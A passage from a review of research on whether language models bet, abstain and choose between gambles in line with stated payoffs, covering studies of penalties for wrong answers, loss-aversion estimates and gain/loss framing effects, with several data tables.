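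Comparing stakes from different rounds is less reliable. The average bankroll grew from 1 million to 4.3 million coins by the last round, so predictors could bet more, and their accuracy rose from 75.3% in the first round to 87.2% in the fourth. Stakes and accuracy would therefore have risen together to some extent even if predictors had spread their coins at random within each round. This makes the overall relation look stronger, but it can't explain the 99% accuracy, which is well above the average for any round. In one run, Qwen also staked a single coin on every prediction in the first round. Those 150 bets make up about a sixth of the lowest category and don't show which predictions it trusted.

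Predictors could also do well by judging the models instead of the questions. Four of the six models answered between 90% and 97% of the questions correctly, while the other two answered 22% and 38% correctly. A predictor that always expected the four strong models to be right and the two weak ones to be wrong would be correct 86% of the time without reading any questions, compared with 81.5% for the actual predictors. If it bet heavily on the strong models and lightly on the weak ones, it would be right on 94% of its large bets and 70% of its small ones, which is fairly close to Todasco's result. A model betting on its own answers can't use this shortcut, because the same model answers every question.

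Todasco also ran a version without bets, in which predictors answered only yes or no. They were right 79.1% of the time, which was not a statistically significant difference from the betting condition. The bets also indicated how confident the predictors were, but asking for a confidence rating might have done the same. The experiment didn't test this, so it doesn't show that stakes work better than ratings.

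### The same answer with different stakes

None of these four studies changes the sums at risk while keeping the answer the same. Wang's models could always win or lose up to 10 points, and the largest bet in Todasco's game was always 100,000 coins. When a model bets little, the data can't show whether the cause is doubt, loss aversion, a misunderstanding of the payoff or a habit of using the numbers as a rating scale.

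Fleming and Dolan had to average over many different strings. With a language model, an experimenter can save one answer and present it with the same question in separate conversations, asking for a bet of up to 10 points in one and up to 1,000 in another, so that only the stakes differ.

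## Do language models adjust to the size and asymmetry of the payoff?

If a bettor maximises her expected score, raising the maximum bet from 10 points to 1,000 should not change how boldly she bets, because her break-even confidence depends only on the ratio of loss to gain. If an even bet becomes one that wins 1 point and loses 9, her break-even confidence rises from 50% to 90%, and she should bet more cautiously.

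A fixed λ doesn't make caution depend on scale either. If a model bets more cautiously when all the payoffs grow in proportion, as Fleming and Dolan's participants did at £10, it must be responding to something else. If it bets more cautiously when losses grow relative to gains, it is taking their ratio into account. Experimenters need to try both changes, because a model that ignores every number in the prompt will bet the same way at every scale, just as a model with a fixed λ would.

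Most experiments that vary these payoffs let models abstain instead of choosing a stake.

### Abstention as a bet with a fixed alternative

Suppose a correct answer earns G points, a wrong one loses L and abstaining earns A. Answering has the higher expected score when pG − (1 − p)L is above A, which means

p > (L + A)/(G + L).

Answering corresponds to the high stake, and abstaining corresponds to a low stake that earns the same whether or not the model would have been right. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and abstaining earns 0.4, the break-even confidence is 1.4/2, or 70%. Multiplying all three payoffs by the same number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change this threshold.

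An abstention experiment can therefore show whether a model requires more confidence when errors are penalized more heavily. A wager with unequal gains and losses requires the same adjustment. But abstaining usually leaves no answer to score, so the experiment can't show how well the model separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Models may also have learned to always answer, or to say "I don't know" to certain kinds of question. These habits might not affect how much a model stakes on an answer it has already given, so a model that fails to abstain could still wager sensibly.

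### Penalties of up to 100 points

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a test called RiskEval, which varied the penalty for a wrong answer between 0.1 and 100 points. A correct answer always earned 1 point and abstaining earned nothing. They tested ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and two open models that reason at length before answering. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (very hard questions written by experts). The prompt stated the scoring rule and asked for an answer and a confidence level.

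Break-even confidence is 9% with a penalty of 0.1, 50% with a penalty of 1, 91% with a penalty of 10 and 99% with a penalty of 100. A model that is 70% sure should answer at a penalty of 1 and abstain at 10.

Wang and colleagues report that the models almost never abstained, even at the highest penalties, and that their accuracy and stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty. The clearest case was GPT-5-nano on GPQA. With penalties of 10 or more, its stated confidence averaged 68%, but it made the better choice between answering and abstaining, given that confidence, on only 0.5% of questions. Its average score, divided by one plus the penalty, was −0.27. Applying the break-even rule to its stated confidence, instead of leaving the decision to the model, would have raised that score to zero.

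Loss aversion should instead make a model abstain more than the rule requires, because a λ of 2.25 raises the break-even confidence at a penalty of 10 from 91% to 96%. Answering at 68% confidence would be justified only if λ were about 0.2 or less at a penalty of 10, and 0.02 or less at a penalty of 100. A simpler explanation is that the penalty had little influence on the decision.

For some of the other models, overconfidence is a better explanation. On GSM8K, Llama 4 Maverick's stated confidence averaged 99.9%, so by its own estimate, answering was usually the better choice even at a penalty of 100. On HLE, GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence averaged 91%, although most of its answers were wrong. Such a model can fail to abstain even if it takes full account of the penalty, because it overestimates the chance that its answers are correct.

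The prompt may also have encouraged answering, because it included an instruction after the scoring rule to provide the "best answer". In a second version, Wang and colleagues added an instruction to use the stated confidence when deciding and to abstain if it was too low. This made almost no difference, so overlooking the option to abstain probably doesn't explain the models' behaviour.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested 11 models that were then at the frontier on GSM8K, GPQA and a set of medical questions. They set penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 points for wrong answers and told the models to maximise their expected score. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions while getting more than 10% wrong. A model that answers everything and is right 90% of the time gains an average of 0.8 points per question when the penalty is 1, but loses 1.6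 when it is 25 and 9.1 when it is 100.

Models trained to reason, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner, responded to the penalties no better than the others. Mohamadi and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards any answer over none, conclude that prompts cannot override that training, and propose training with penalties instead. But a model that wrongly thinks each answer is 99.5% likely to be correct should answer even when the penalty for an error is 100 points. Error rates alone don't show how much of the problem was overconfidence and how much was disregard of the penalty.

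### Instructions change abstention more than thresholds do

Prompts can make models abstain far more often than this. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, raised average abstention from 20% to 91% by adding one line to the prompt telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain".

The experiment used 12 saved versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters). Its scoring rule, from Kalai and colleagues, gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining, so the break-even confidence is t. With t = 0.9, the incentives are the same as if a correct answer earned 1 point, an error lost 9 and abstaining earned nothing. However, no outcome under the actual rule scores below zero, so loss aversion would not affect a model that measures gains and losses from zero. The table gives the average abstention rate on 500 factual questions.

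| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Stating the rule and adding the line both increased abstention, but raising the threshold did not. Without the line, models abstained slightly less as the threshold rose, when they should have abstained more. On average, models abstained at one threshold but answered at a higher one on 13.5% of questions, which a bettor with a fixed confidence in her answer should never do. Moon notes that the stated threshold could have changed the models' confidence.

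With the line, abstention was already so high at t = 0.5 that it could hardly rise. But in four other models that abstained on 38% to 66% of questions, raising the threshold increased abstention by at most 3.4 percentage points.

With the added line, the models answered only 7% of the questions, and this also wasn't simply an accurate response to how few answers they had right. When Moon corrected the models' own assessments of their answers using known results, 46% of the answers passed the 50% threshold, and 71% of those were right.

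In a second test, the model did not need to judge its answer. Moon showed it one of its own answers, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give that answer or abstain under the rule. Response to the threshold, which is 1 for a model that follows the rule exactly and 0 for one that ignores it, averaged only 0.04. The average rose to 0.18 when Moon posed the same choice without any question or answer.

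Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better in this test, scoring 0.46 and 0.31, yet raising the threshold changed abstention on their own answers by only about three points. A model can thus respond to a threshold when it is given the probability and still fail to apply one to its own answers.

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, also found that instructions mattered more than penalties. They removed the correct option from 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics questions and let models choose a remaining option or abstain. They told the models that a correct answer would earn 4 points, that a wrong one would lose 0.5, 1 or 2 points, and that all the options might be wrong. On questions it had consistently solved when the correct option was there, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option 13.1%, 12.8% and 13.2% of the time at the three penalties. When the prompt stated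 the penalty but didn't say that all the options might be wrong, the figure at 1 point rose from 12.8% to 23.5%.

The flat result isn't necessarily a mistake. Abstaining was the best choice at every penalty, so a model that had detected that the correct option was missing had no reason to change its behaviour. The penalty should affect behaviour only when the model is unsure whether a correct option remains. In that case, break-even confidence rises from 11% to 33% as the penalty rises from 0.5 to 2 points.

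### Larger rewards for abstaining

Some models adjust. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025), by Wu and colleagues, gave models multiple-choice questions under four pairs of payoffs. In the first two, a correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8 or 4. In the last two, a correct answer earned 4 or 8 points and a wrong one lost 1. Refusing scored 0, so the break-even confidence was 89%, 80%, 20% and 11%, respectively. A blind guess among four options has a 25% chance of being right, so a model should never refuse under the last two.

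According to Moon, the frontier models in that study refused more often as the penalty grew, but still departed from the best strategy. They chose better when the researchers posed the decision by itself, or split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score.

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for abstaining as well as the penalty. They asked GPT-5 mini 14,267 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions, many of them obscure. Their appendix gives the identifier of a different model, GPT-5.5, so it is unclear which they used. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1.

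| Reward for "I don't know" | Break-even confidence | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| None stated | 50% | 85% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 69% |
| 0.4 | 70% | 69% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 68% |
| 0.8 | 90% | 65% |

Offering 0.2 points for abstaining reduced the share of questions answered by 16 percentage points. Raising the reward from 0.2 to 0.8 reduced that share by only another 4 percentage points, although break-even confidence rose by 30 percentage points. Moon suggests that whether a prompt rewards abstention may matter more than the size of the reward.

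More extreme payoffs show how weak the response was. The last column below follows from the published error rates.

| Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Break-even confidence | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 69% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1% | 75% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99% | 69% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never answer | 43% |

Multiplying the penalty by 100 had no visible effect. Increasing the reward for a correct answer or for abstaining shifted the model's behavior in the right direction, but by far too little. In the last row, a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns 40, so answering is a mistake however confident the model is.

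Zong and colleagues also multiplied all three payoffs in the first row by 10, 100 and 1,000. The model answered 64%, 68% and 67% of the questions, compared with 69% originally. They conclude that the model responds to relative payoffs rather than absolute ones. The scaling results fit that conclusion, but the model also hardly reacted to the hundredfold penalty, which greatly changed the relative payoffs. A general insensitivity to the numbers would explain both results.

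The prompt also told the model to say "I don't know" if it truly did not know, which is a standard for abstaining that doesn't depend on points. When the researchers kept the payoffs the same but added five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence, the share of questions answered fell from 69% to 56%. This was a larger effect than most of the payoff changes had.

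### A stricter criterion with the same insight

Zong and colleagues required a best guess after every "I don't know", so their data also show whether the model abstained on the questions it would have gotten wrong. If answering outright counts as a high stake and abstaining as a low one, the hit rate is the share of all correct answers, including guesses, that the model gave outright. The false-alarm rate is the share of all wrong answers, including guesses, that it gave outright.

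Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.4 lowered the hit rate from 96% to 90% and the false-alarm rate from 75% to 52%. Sensitivity (d′), the model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, rose only slightly, from about 1.1 to 1.2, while the criterion c rose from −1.24 to −0.67. The study's measure of abstention quality, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, almost doubled, from 0.21 to 0.38. Most of this improvement came from the stricter criterion.

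The reward of 0.4 gave GPT-5 mini a reason to become more cautious, because it raised the model's break-even confidence from 50% to 70%. Fleming and Dolan's participants also became stricter, even though their odds did not change.

Two pairs of payoff schemes in this experiment come closer to a test for loss aversion. In the first pair, one scheme gave 0 points for a wrong answer and 0.6 for abstaining, while the other deducted 1 point for a wrong answer and gave 0.2 for abstaining. Doubling the payoffs in the first scheme and subtracting one point gives the second, so break-even confidence is 60% in both. GPT-5 mini answered 74% of questions without the deduction and 69% with it. In the other pair, where break-even confidence was 80%, it answered 74% and 68%.

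This fits mild loss aversion, but GPT-4o mini, an older model, showed no consistent difference. GPT-5 mini might also have been more cautious because the prompt mentioned a penalty, whatever its size. That explanation is more likely given that a penalty of 100 points did not affect its behavior.

### Bets on patients, games and experiments

The best evidence that models can follow unequal odds comes from bets on events. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave a range of models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. These are not post-decision wagers, because the models were not betting on answers they had already given.

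The researchers described the same decision in three ways. They told the model to act above a certain probability, told it how much worse one kind of error was than the other, or offered it a bet. A bet that wins 2 points or loses 1 breaks even at a 33% chance of winning, and the threshold for acting is also 33% when missing a real case is twice as bad as a false alarm. The threshold falls to 20% at 4 to 1, 10% at 9 to 1 and 5% at 19 to 1. A model that maximises its expected score should make the same decision whichever description it is given.

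Smolin and Wilder then tested whether a single probability for each case could account for a model's decisions. They inferred this probability from some of the model's responses and used it to predict the others. The predictions were accurate for the most capable models, even when the researchers fitted their method to two of the descriptions and applied it to the third. These models acted much as if they were comparing a probability with the threshold. Weaker models also acted more often when the inferred probability was higher, but the relation was loose and their thresholds did not always match the instructions.

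Accurate predictions don't by themselves rule out loss aversion. A bettor with λ = 2.25 needs 53% confidence instead of 33% to accept the 2-to-1 bet, but her decisions are just as consistent. A method that estimates a separate threshold for each question would predict them equally well. Applying predictions from one description to another is a harder test, because if a model required extra confidence only for bets, predictions based on the stated probability thresholds would be less accurate. The results are therefore modest evidence against strong loss aversion specific to bets in the most capable models.

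### Paying for an expert's answer

*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on 2,291 multiple-choice questions. For each question, the model could answer by itself or use an expert's answer. A correct answer from either source earned 1 point and a wrong one earned nothing, but the model lost points for consulting the expert.

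The choice resembles abstention, except that the alternative to answering has an uncertain payoff instead of a fixed one. Asking the expert is worthwhile if the expert's accuracy minus the penalty for asking is higher than the model's chance of being right. If the expert is 80% accurate and the penalty is 0.1 points, the model should ask when it is less than 70% sure.

When asking the expert deducts 1.5 points, the largest deduction, a model always scores higher by answering itself. Asking leaves it with at most −0.5 points, even if the expert is correct, while its own answer earns 0 or 1. The seven models still asked on 21% to 94% of trials.

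Loss aversion can't explain why a model would ask for the expert's help here. Asking guarantees a loss and answering alone never scores below zero, so a loss-averse model should be especially likely to answer alone. General risk aversion can't explain it either, because the worst result of answering alone is better than the best result of asking. Anyone who prefers more points to fewer should refuse the help, whatever their confidence or attitude to risk.

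Smaller costs also had the wrong effect in several models. Based on the researchers' estimates of the models' confidence, raising the cost of asking from 0 to 0.1 should have reduced asking by 10 to 16 percentage points, but four of the seven models asked 12 to 14 points more often. When You and colleagues charged the models for answering alone instead, six of the seven again adjusted less than they should have. A loss-averse model would have shifted away from whichever option carried the charge.

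Part of the explanation may be that mentioning a cost draws attention to the expert. Telling the models that the expert would reply after 0 seconds, with no points at stake, made five of them ask more often, by up to 23 percentage points. The models also had trouble with the calculation. When given the relevant accuracies and costs, they chose the option with the higher expected score only 59% to 69% of the time, compared with 83% to 99.7% when both expected scores were already worked out.

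All seven models did, however, ask more often on questions where they were less confident, so their choices weren't random. But the payoffs did not change those choices as they should have.

In a broader test of 46 models from nine developers, the failure was common but not universal. With a 1.5-point penalty for asking, 16 models clearly asked on more than half the questions, while for 18 the data don't establish a rate above even 5%.

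### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the models tested. Smolin and Wilder found that more capable models came closer to a consistent threshold, and most of Moon's models were small. But capability alone doesn't explain the disagreement, because frontier models hardly responded to penalties in Mohamadi and colleagues' tests but did in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*. Many of the models in these studies date from 2025, so the strongest models of late 2026 may behave differently.

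The range of the payoffs also matters, because a higher threshold changes the best decision only for answers whose confidence lies between the old threshold and the new one. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 moves break-even confidence from 50% to 99%. If a model puts nearly all its answers above 99%, as some did on GSM8K, its decisions should stay the same. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* varied break-even confidence from 11% to 89%, a range over which a moderately confident model should change more of its decisions.

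Models may also respond to a threshold without applying it accurately. According to Moon, Kumaran and colleagues found that large models abstained more when told to use a higher threshold, but GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

Reasoning seems to help when the prompt breaks the decision into steps, as it did for Wu and colleagues, and the expected-score results of You and colleagues support this. Training a model to reason doesn't ensure it will take those steps unprompted, which would explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than the others. Zong and colleagues set GPT-5 mini to its minimum level of reasoning, so their results may understate what it can do.

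People became more cautious with larger stakes and, in Higham's test, with larger penalties. GPT-5 mini, by contrast, showed no steady trend when every payoff grew a thousandfold, and its behavior did not respond to a hundredfold penalty that should have made it far more cautious.

Wording can still make a model look loss-averse. When Moon added a single line about how to reply, models abstained on 93% of questions at a threshold of 50%, far more than their accuracy justified. An experimenter who tested only that threshold might infer a very high λ, even though the rule contained no losses and the added line caused the extra caution.

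## Are language models loss-averse, and does gain or loss wording change their answers?

Choices between gambles measure loss aversion more directly than abstention does, because the prompt includes the odds and the model doesn't have to judge its own answer.

### Estimating λ from gambles

A common way to measure loss aversion is to offer coin tosses with a fixed possible gain and varying possible losses. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) sets the possible gain at $6. If a model accepts a toss that could lose $4 but refuses one that could lose $5, a loss between $4 and $5 weighs as much as a gain of $6, so λ is between 6/5 and 6/4. The researchers use the average of the two ratios, 1.35.

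Other researchers fit an equation like Fleming and Dolan's to hundreds of choices. In its simplest form, it gives a gain of x the value xᵅ and a loss of x the value −λxᵅ. The equation predicts that the model will gamble more often the more the gamble's value exceeds that of the sure option. Another parameter describes how consistently the model picks the option with the higher value.

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, explain why only gambles that mix a gain with a loss can reveal λ. In a choice between losing £3 for certain and an even chance of losing £6 or nothing, every outcome is a loss or zero, so λ multiplies the value of both options and can't change which one is better. A higher λ widens the difference between them, but so does greater consistency. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a comparison of reasoning and conversational models,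 notes that such choices reveal only the product of λ and consistency.

Very consistent choices also make λ hard to measure. A model might refuse a coin toss that wins or loses £5 but accept one that wins £6 or loses £5. Any λ between 1 and 1.2 fits those choices, but the model might also have no loss aversion and simply refuse when the options are equally good. Marks and Vollberg found models that behaved almost exactly like this in a stock-trading task. The equation gave those models a λ of 1.11, which the researchers rightly do not interpret.

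### Why a framing effect doesn't establish loss aversion

A framing effect is a change in people's choices when the same outcomes are described differently. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 disease problem, 600 people are at risk. One version offers a choice between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. The other offers a choice between 400 people dying for certain and a two-in-three chance that all 600 die. People tend to prefer the certain option in the first version and the gamble in the second, even though the outcomes are the same.

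Prospect theory can explain this switch without loss aversion. With an α of 0.88, a standard human estimate, saving 200 people has a value of 106, and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 has a value of 93. The certain option is better. In the version about deaths, the certain option has a value of −195λ and the gamble −186λ, so the gamble is better at any λ, including 1. If α is 1, the two options are equally good in both versions, and even a λ of 3 doesn't produce a switch. (This calculation leaves out prospect theory's adjustments to probabilities.)

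Wording can trigger loss aversion if it changes which outcomes the bettor counts as losses, as when an experimenter adds one point to both outcomes of a wager. But the experimenter still needs mixed gambles to separate loss aversion from other reactions to the wording.

### Nine models choosing between gambles

Marks and Vollberg tested nine models from six developers in June 2026. For each model, they simulated 30 participants, who each made 90 choices between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. The sums ranged from £0.20 to £12. A third of the gambles mixed a possible gain with a possible loss, and a participant who refused one of these neither gained nor lost money.

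The researchers estimated λ from the mixed gambles, using an equation with separate values of α for gains and losses. The break-even figures in the table follow from their estimates. The last column shows how well the same kind of equation predicted each model's choices when the researchers fitted it to all the gambles.

| Model | λ | Break-even confidence, £1 bet | Break-even confidence, £10 bet | Choices predicted |
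|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.59 | 61% | 54% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.19 | 54% | 51% | 87% |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.08 | 52% | 50% | 93% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.08 | 52% | 51% | 94% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.05 | 51% | 51% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.04 | 51% | 51% | 92% |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.03 | 51% | 50% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.03 | 51% | 51% | 73% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | 47% | 45% | 76% |

All nine values are below the human benchmarks of about 2, and most are close to 1. The highest, for Llama 4 Maverick, is the least trustworthy because the equation predicted that model's choices worse than a constant rate of gambling would have. Maverick took the gamble on only 32% of trials where the gamble had the higher expected value, and on 23% where it had the lower. GPT-4o mini, by contrast, accepted more than half the gambles with the lower expected value.

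Most of the models also chose the sure option more often when both options had the same expected value, taking the gamble on 11% to 38% of these trials. The trials included gambles without losses, so this may reflect a general preference for certainty.

The estimates also depend on how the gambles are presented. In a simpler fit to all the gambles, Kimi K2.5 had a λ of 1.07 when each choice came in a separate prompt. Its λ rose to 1.18 when the prompt included its earlier answers, and to 1.28 when one prompt listed all the gambles. GPT-5 nano stayed between 1.01 and 1.04 in all three formats.

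With a loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of 1.28, an even bet breaks even at 56% confidence. This rises to 61% for Llama 4 Maverick's λ of 1.59, and to 69% for the standard human value of 2.25. Llama 4 Maverick's α differs between gains and losses, so its break-even confidence depends on the stake, falling from 61% for a £1 bet to 54% for a £10 bet.

These percentages are only predictions for post-decision wagers, because the models were told that each outcome had a 50% chance. In a post-decision wager, a model has to judge the chance that its own answer is right. Moon's experiments showed that a model can respond to a threshold when the prompt states the probability and still ignore it for its own answers.

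If the predictions hold, loss aversion will rarely affect wagers. A λ of 1.28 would change the best choice in an even bet only for answers with confidence between 50% and 56%. At 80% confidence, it would lower the best quadratic wager from 0.80 to 0.76, whereas the best wager for someone with a λ of 2.25 would be 0.64.

Estimates from other studies vary more between models. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a λ of 1.54 for a Qwen model, while *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds values near 1 for Qwen3 models that reason before answering. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) reports high loss aversion in GPT-3.5 but none in the later GPT-4.1, which may even have favoured losses. These studies use different tasks and equations, which may explain some of the variation.

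### Gains felt stronger than losses

Marks and Vollberg also asked the models to rate how each win or loss would feel, from −50 to +50. People in a similar experiment had rated equal gains and losses about equally. When each outcome came in a separate prompt, eight of the nine models rated gains more strongly than equal losses at every amount. The ninth, Llama 3.1 70B, did so above about £2. Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of £6 to £12 at the top of the scale, but losses of the same size only halfway from zero to the bottom.

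The models' choices showed little of this preference for gains. Gemini 3 Flash's λ of 1.04 suggests a slight bias against losses. The ratings also changed when one prompt listed all the outcomes. GPT-5 nano then rated gains and losses equally, and Kimi K2.5 rated losses slightly more strongly. Asking a model how it would feel about losing a wager could therefore be a poor way to predict how it would bet.

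### The same outcomes described as saved or lost

In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave six models four problems about a disease outbreak, a reserve fund, storm damage and a wildfire. Each problem put 600 people, hectares or other units at risk. The safe option saved a third of them for certain, and the gamble saved either all or none. Each model answered each problem 30 times in gain wording and 30 times in loss wording. The table shows how often each model chose the safe option.

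| Model | Gain wording | Loss wording | Gap in points | Gap with up to four information cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 7 |

These effects are large, and every model shifted in the direction that prospect theory predicts. But GPT-4o mini, which has a gap of 60 points here, has a λ of 0.88 in Marks and Vollberg's gambles. Although that estimate is rough because the equation fitted the model's choices poorly, it gives no sign of the loss aversion that the framing effect might suggest.

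The last column comes from a version in which models could read up to four cards with more information about the options. The gap between gain and loss wording shrank in five of the six models. But most of the cards gave reasons against the gamble. Without cards, the models already chose the safe option 83% to 100% of the time under gain wording, so the cards could raise that rate more under loss wording. The gap could therefore have shrunk even if the models were just as sensitive to wording as before.

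Chandramouli and Gernand also tested 198 students. When the students had opened at most one card, they chose the safe option 19 percentage points less often with loss wording than with gain wording. The students' results are only roughly comparable with the models' because the students always saw the loss problems last, and those problems were about different topics from the gain problems.

Reasoning may reduce the effect of gain or loss wording. According to Chandramouli and Gernand, *Mind the (DH) Gap!* compared 20 models and found that conversational models were sensitive to this wording while reasoning models were not. The six models that Chandramouli and Gernand tested themselves had to answer without reasoning first, so a reasoning model might choose more consistently on the same problems.

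### Loss wording and self-rated confidence

Wording can also change a model's stated confidence. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights. For example, they described the same treatment as having an "80% chance of success" or a "20% chance of not succeeding". Seven models advised for or against an action, or answered "uncertain", and rated their confidence in that advice from 1 to 5.

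The advice changed category between gain and loss wording in 32.4% of the comparisons, but it switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.63%. The most common change was from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording. When the researchers repeated some of the prompts, answers differed far more often between the two wordings than between repeats of the same wording. In that test, putting the probabilities into a standard form reduced changes of category from 34.2% to 6.7%.

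Loss wording raised the models' self-rated confidence by an average of 0.35 points, whereas the possibility of losing money lowered people's confidence ratings in Lebreton and colleagues' experiments. The models had no money at stake, and part of their increase may come from the many answers that changed from "uncertain" to "no", since a definite recommendation is likely to get a higher confidence rating.

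Three human raters compared 140 pairs of responses without knowing which wording had produced them. They found no significant difference in how certain the responses sounded. Loss wording may therefore have affected the models' confidence ratings more than it affected the language of their advice.

The higher ratings show that a rating can change while the probability stays the same. If an experimenter used loss wording for a bet but not for the confidence rating, the wording alone could cause a gap between the two. The higher ratings aren't evidence that the models became less well calibrated, because the scenarios have no correct answers.

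### The claim that prospect theory emerges in language models

Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, argues that models absorb human attitudes to risk from the language they learn. The experiment used GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning. In each version of several invented scenarios, each model chose 25 times among a safe, a moderately risky and a very risky option with equal expected values.

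Payne scored the options as 0, 1 and 2, from least to most risky. The table gives the average score under loss wording minus the average under gain wording. Prospect theory predicts a positive difference.

| Scenario | Range across the five models |
|---|---|
| Championship game | +1.40 to +1.84 |
| Border dispute | +0.24 to +0.64 |
| Maritime crisis | +0.23 to +0.44 |
| Trade route | −0.36 to +0.08 |
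| Business merger | −0.24 to +0.12 |
| Career change | −0.60 to −0.37 |

The gain and loss versions of the championship question describe different situations, so the result doesn't show that models reverse their preferences when only the description changes, as prospect theory predicts. Across all the models, the riskiest option accounted for 86% of choices under loss wording and 1% under gain wording. In the gain version, the score is tied with two minutes left. In the loss version, the team is 15 points behind, and the safe option only prevents the opponent from adding half a point to its lead. Taking a risk is sensible for a team so far behind because the safe option does nothing to win the game.

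The career scenario produced the reverse effect in every model. Models chose the safe option 87% of the time under loss wording and 42% under gain wording. Translating the border dispute into French reduced GPT-4o's difference from +0.43 to +0.12 and changed Gemini 1.5 Pro's from +0.24 to −0.16. When Payne gave GPT-4o and o3 the choices in purely mathematical form, the framing effects disappeared.

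Payne's conclusion that the context of a scenario strongly affects risk-taking is well supported. Payne's broader claim about prospect theory is weaker, because the theory doesn't predict the reversal in the career scenario. The experiment also gives no estimate of λ, because each version offers either possible gains or chances to prevent a loss, and no gamble mixes the two.

### Loss wording lowered bids in auctions

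Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested loss wording in auctions where the best bid doesn't depend on attitudes to risk. Three bidders each learned what a prize was worth to them and submitted a secret bid. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid.

The best bid is exactly what the prize is worth to the bidder. Suppose it is worth $30 to her and the highest rival bid is $27. If she bids $30, she wins and makes a $3 profit, but if she bids $25, she wins nothing. If the highest rival bid is $20, she wins with either bid and pays $20. Bidding low therefore never reduces the price she pays when she wins, and can only make her miss a profitable win.

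The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. On average, the models bid $2.67 too little with ordinary instructions, $2.51 too little with gain wording and $3.44 too little with loss wording. The loss prompt gave them an initial sum, described outcomes as losses from it and told them to think carefully about what they might lose.

Zhu and colleagues note that a naive application of loss aversion would predict higher bids, the opposite of what they found. A bidder who counts missing the prize as a loss should bid more to avoid it. But if she counts the payment as the loss, she might bid less. A prediction based on loss aversion needs to specify which outcome the bettor treats as a loss, and the wording of a prompt may not settle that.

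The shift of 77 cents is also weak evidence on its own. A similar version, whose prompt gave models an initial sum and described the payment as a deduction from it, increased the shortfall to $3.40. Its effect on the size of bidding errors was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

The effect was stronger when the prompt described the bidder as risk-averse, telling the model that it would pay only $4 for a coin toss worth $0 or $10. The average shortfall grew to $4.71, although risk aversion about coin tosses is no reason to bid less than the prize is worth. The models seem to have treated caution as a general instruction to bid low.

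### Points, pounds and real money

Researchers have used points, dollars and invented currencies in wagers with language models, but none of the studies described here changes only the currency. Marks and Vollberg came close by testing two models with pounds and with percentage changes in share prices. Kimi K2.5 had a λ of 1.18 with pounds, when the prompt included its earlier choices, and 1.01 with percentages, when it didn't. The share-price version also had a different story and used only mixed gambles, so any of these differences could have lowered λ.

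If λ is constant, renaming 10 points as £10 shouldn't affect a bet. But people may weigh losing a pound differently from losing a point, because they can spend a pound. A model might also have learned to associate losing money with warnings and regret, and losing points with games. An experimenter could test this by changing only the unit and keeping the answer and the numbers the same.

The effect of real rewards is also an open question. Telling a model that its winnings are real adds a sentence to the prompt, and that sentence alone may change the bet. An experiment would need to compare that sentence with an actual consequence, such as a change in the model's budget for later tasks.

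### Human patterns or reactions to wording?

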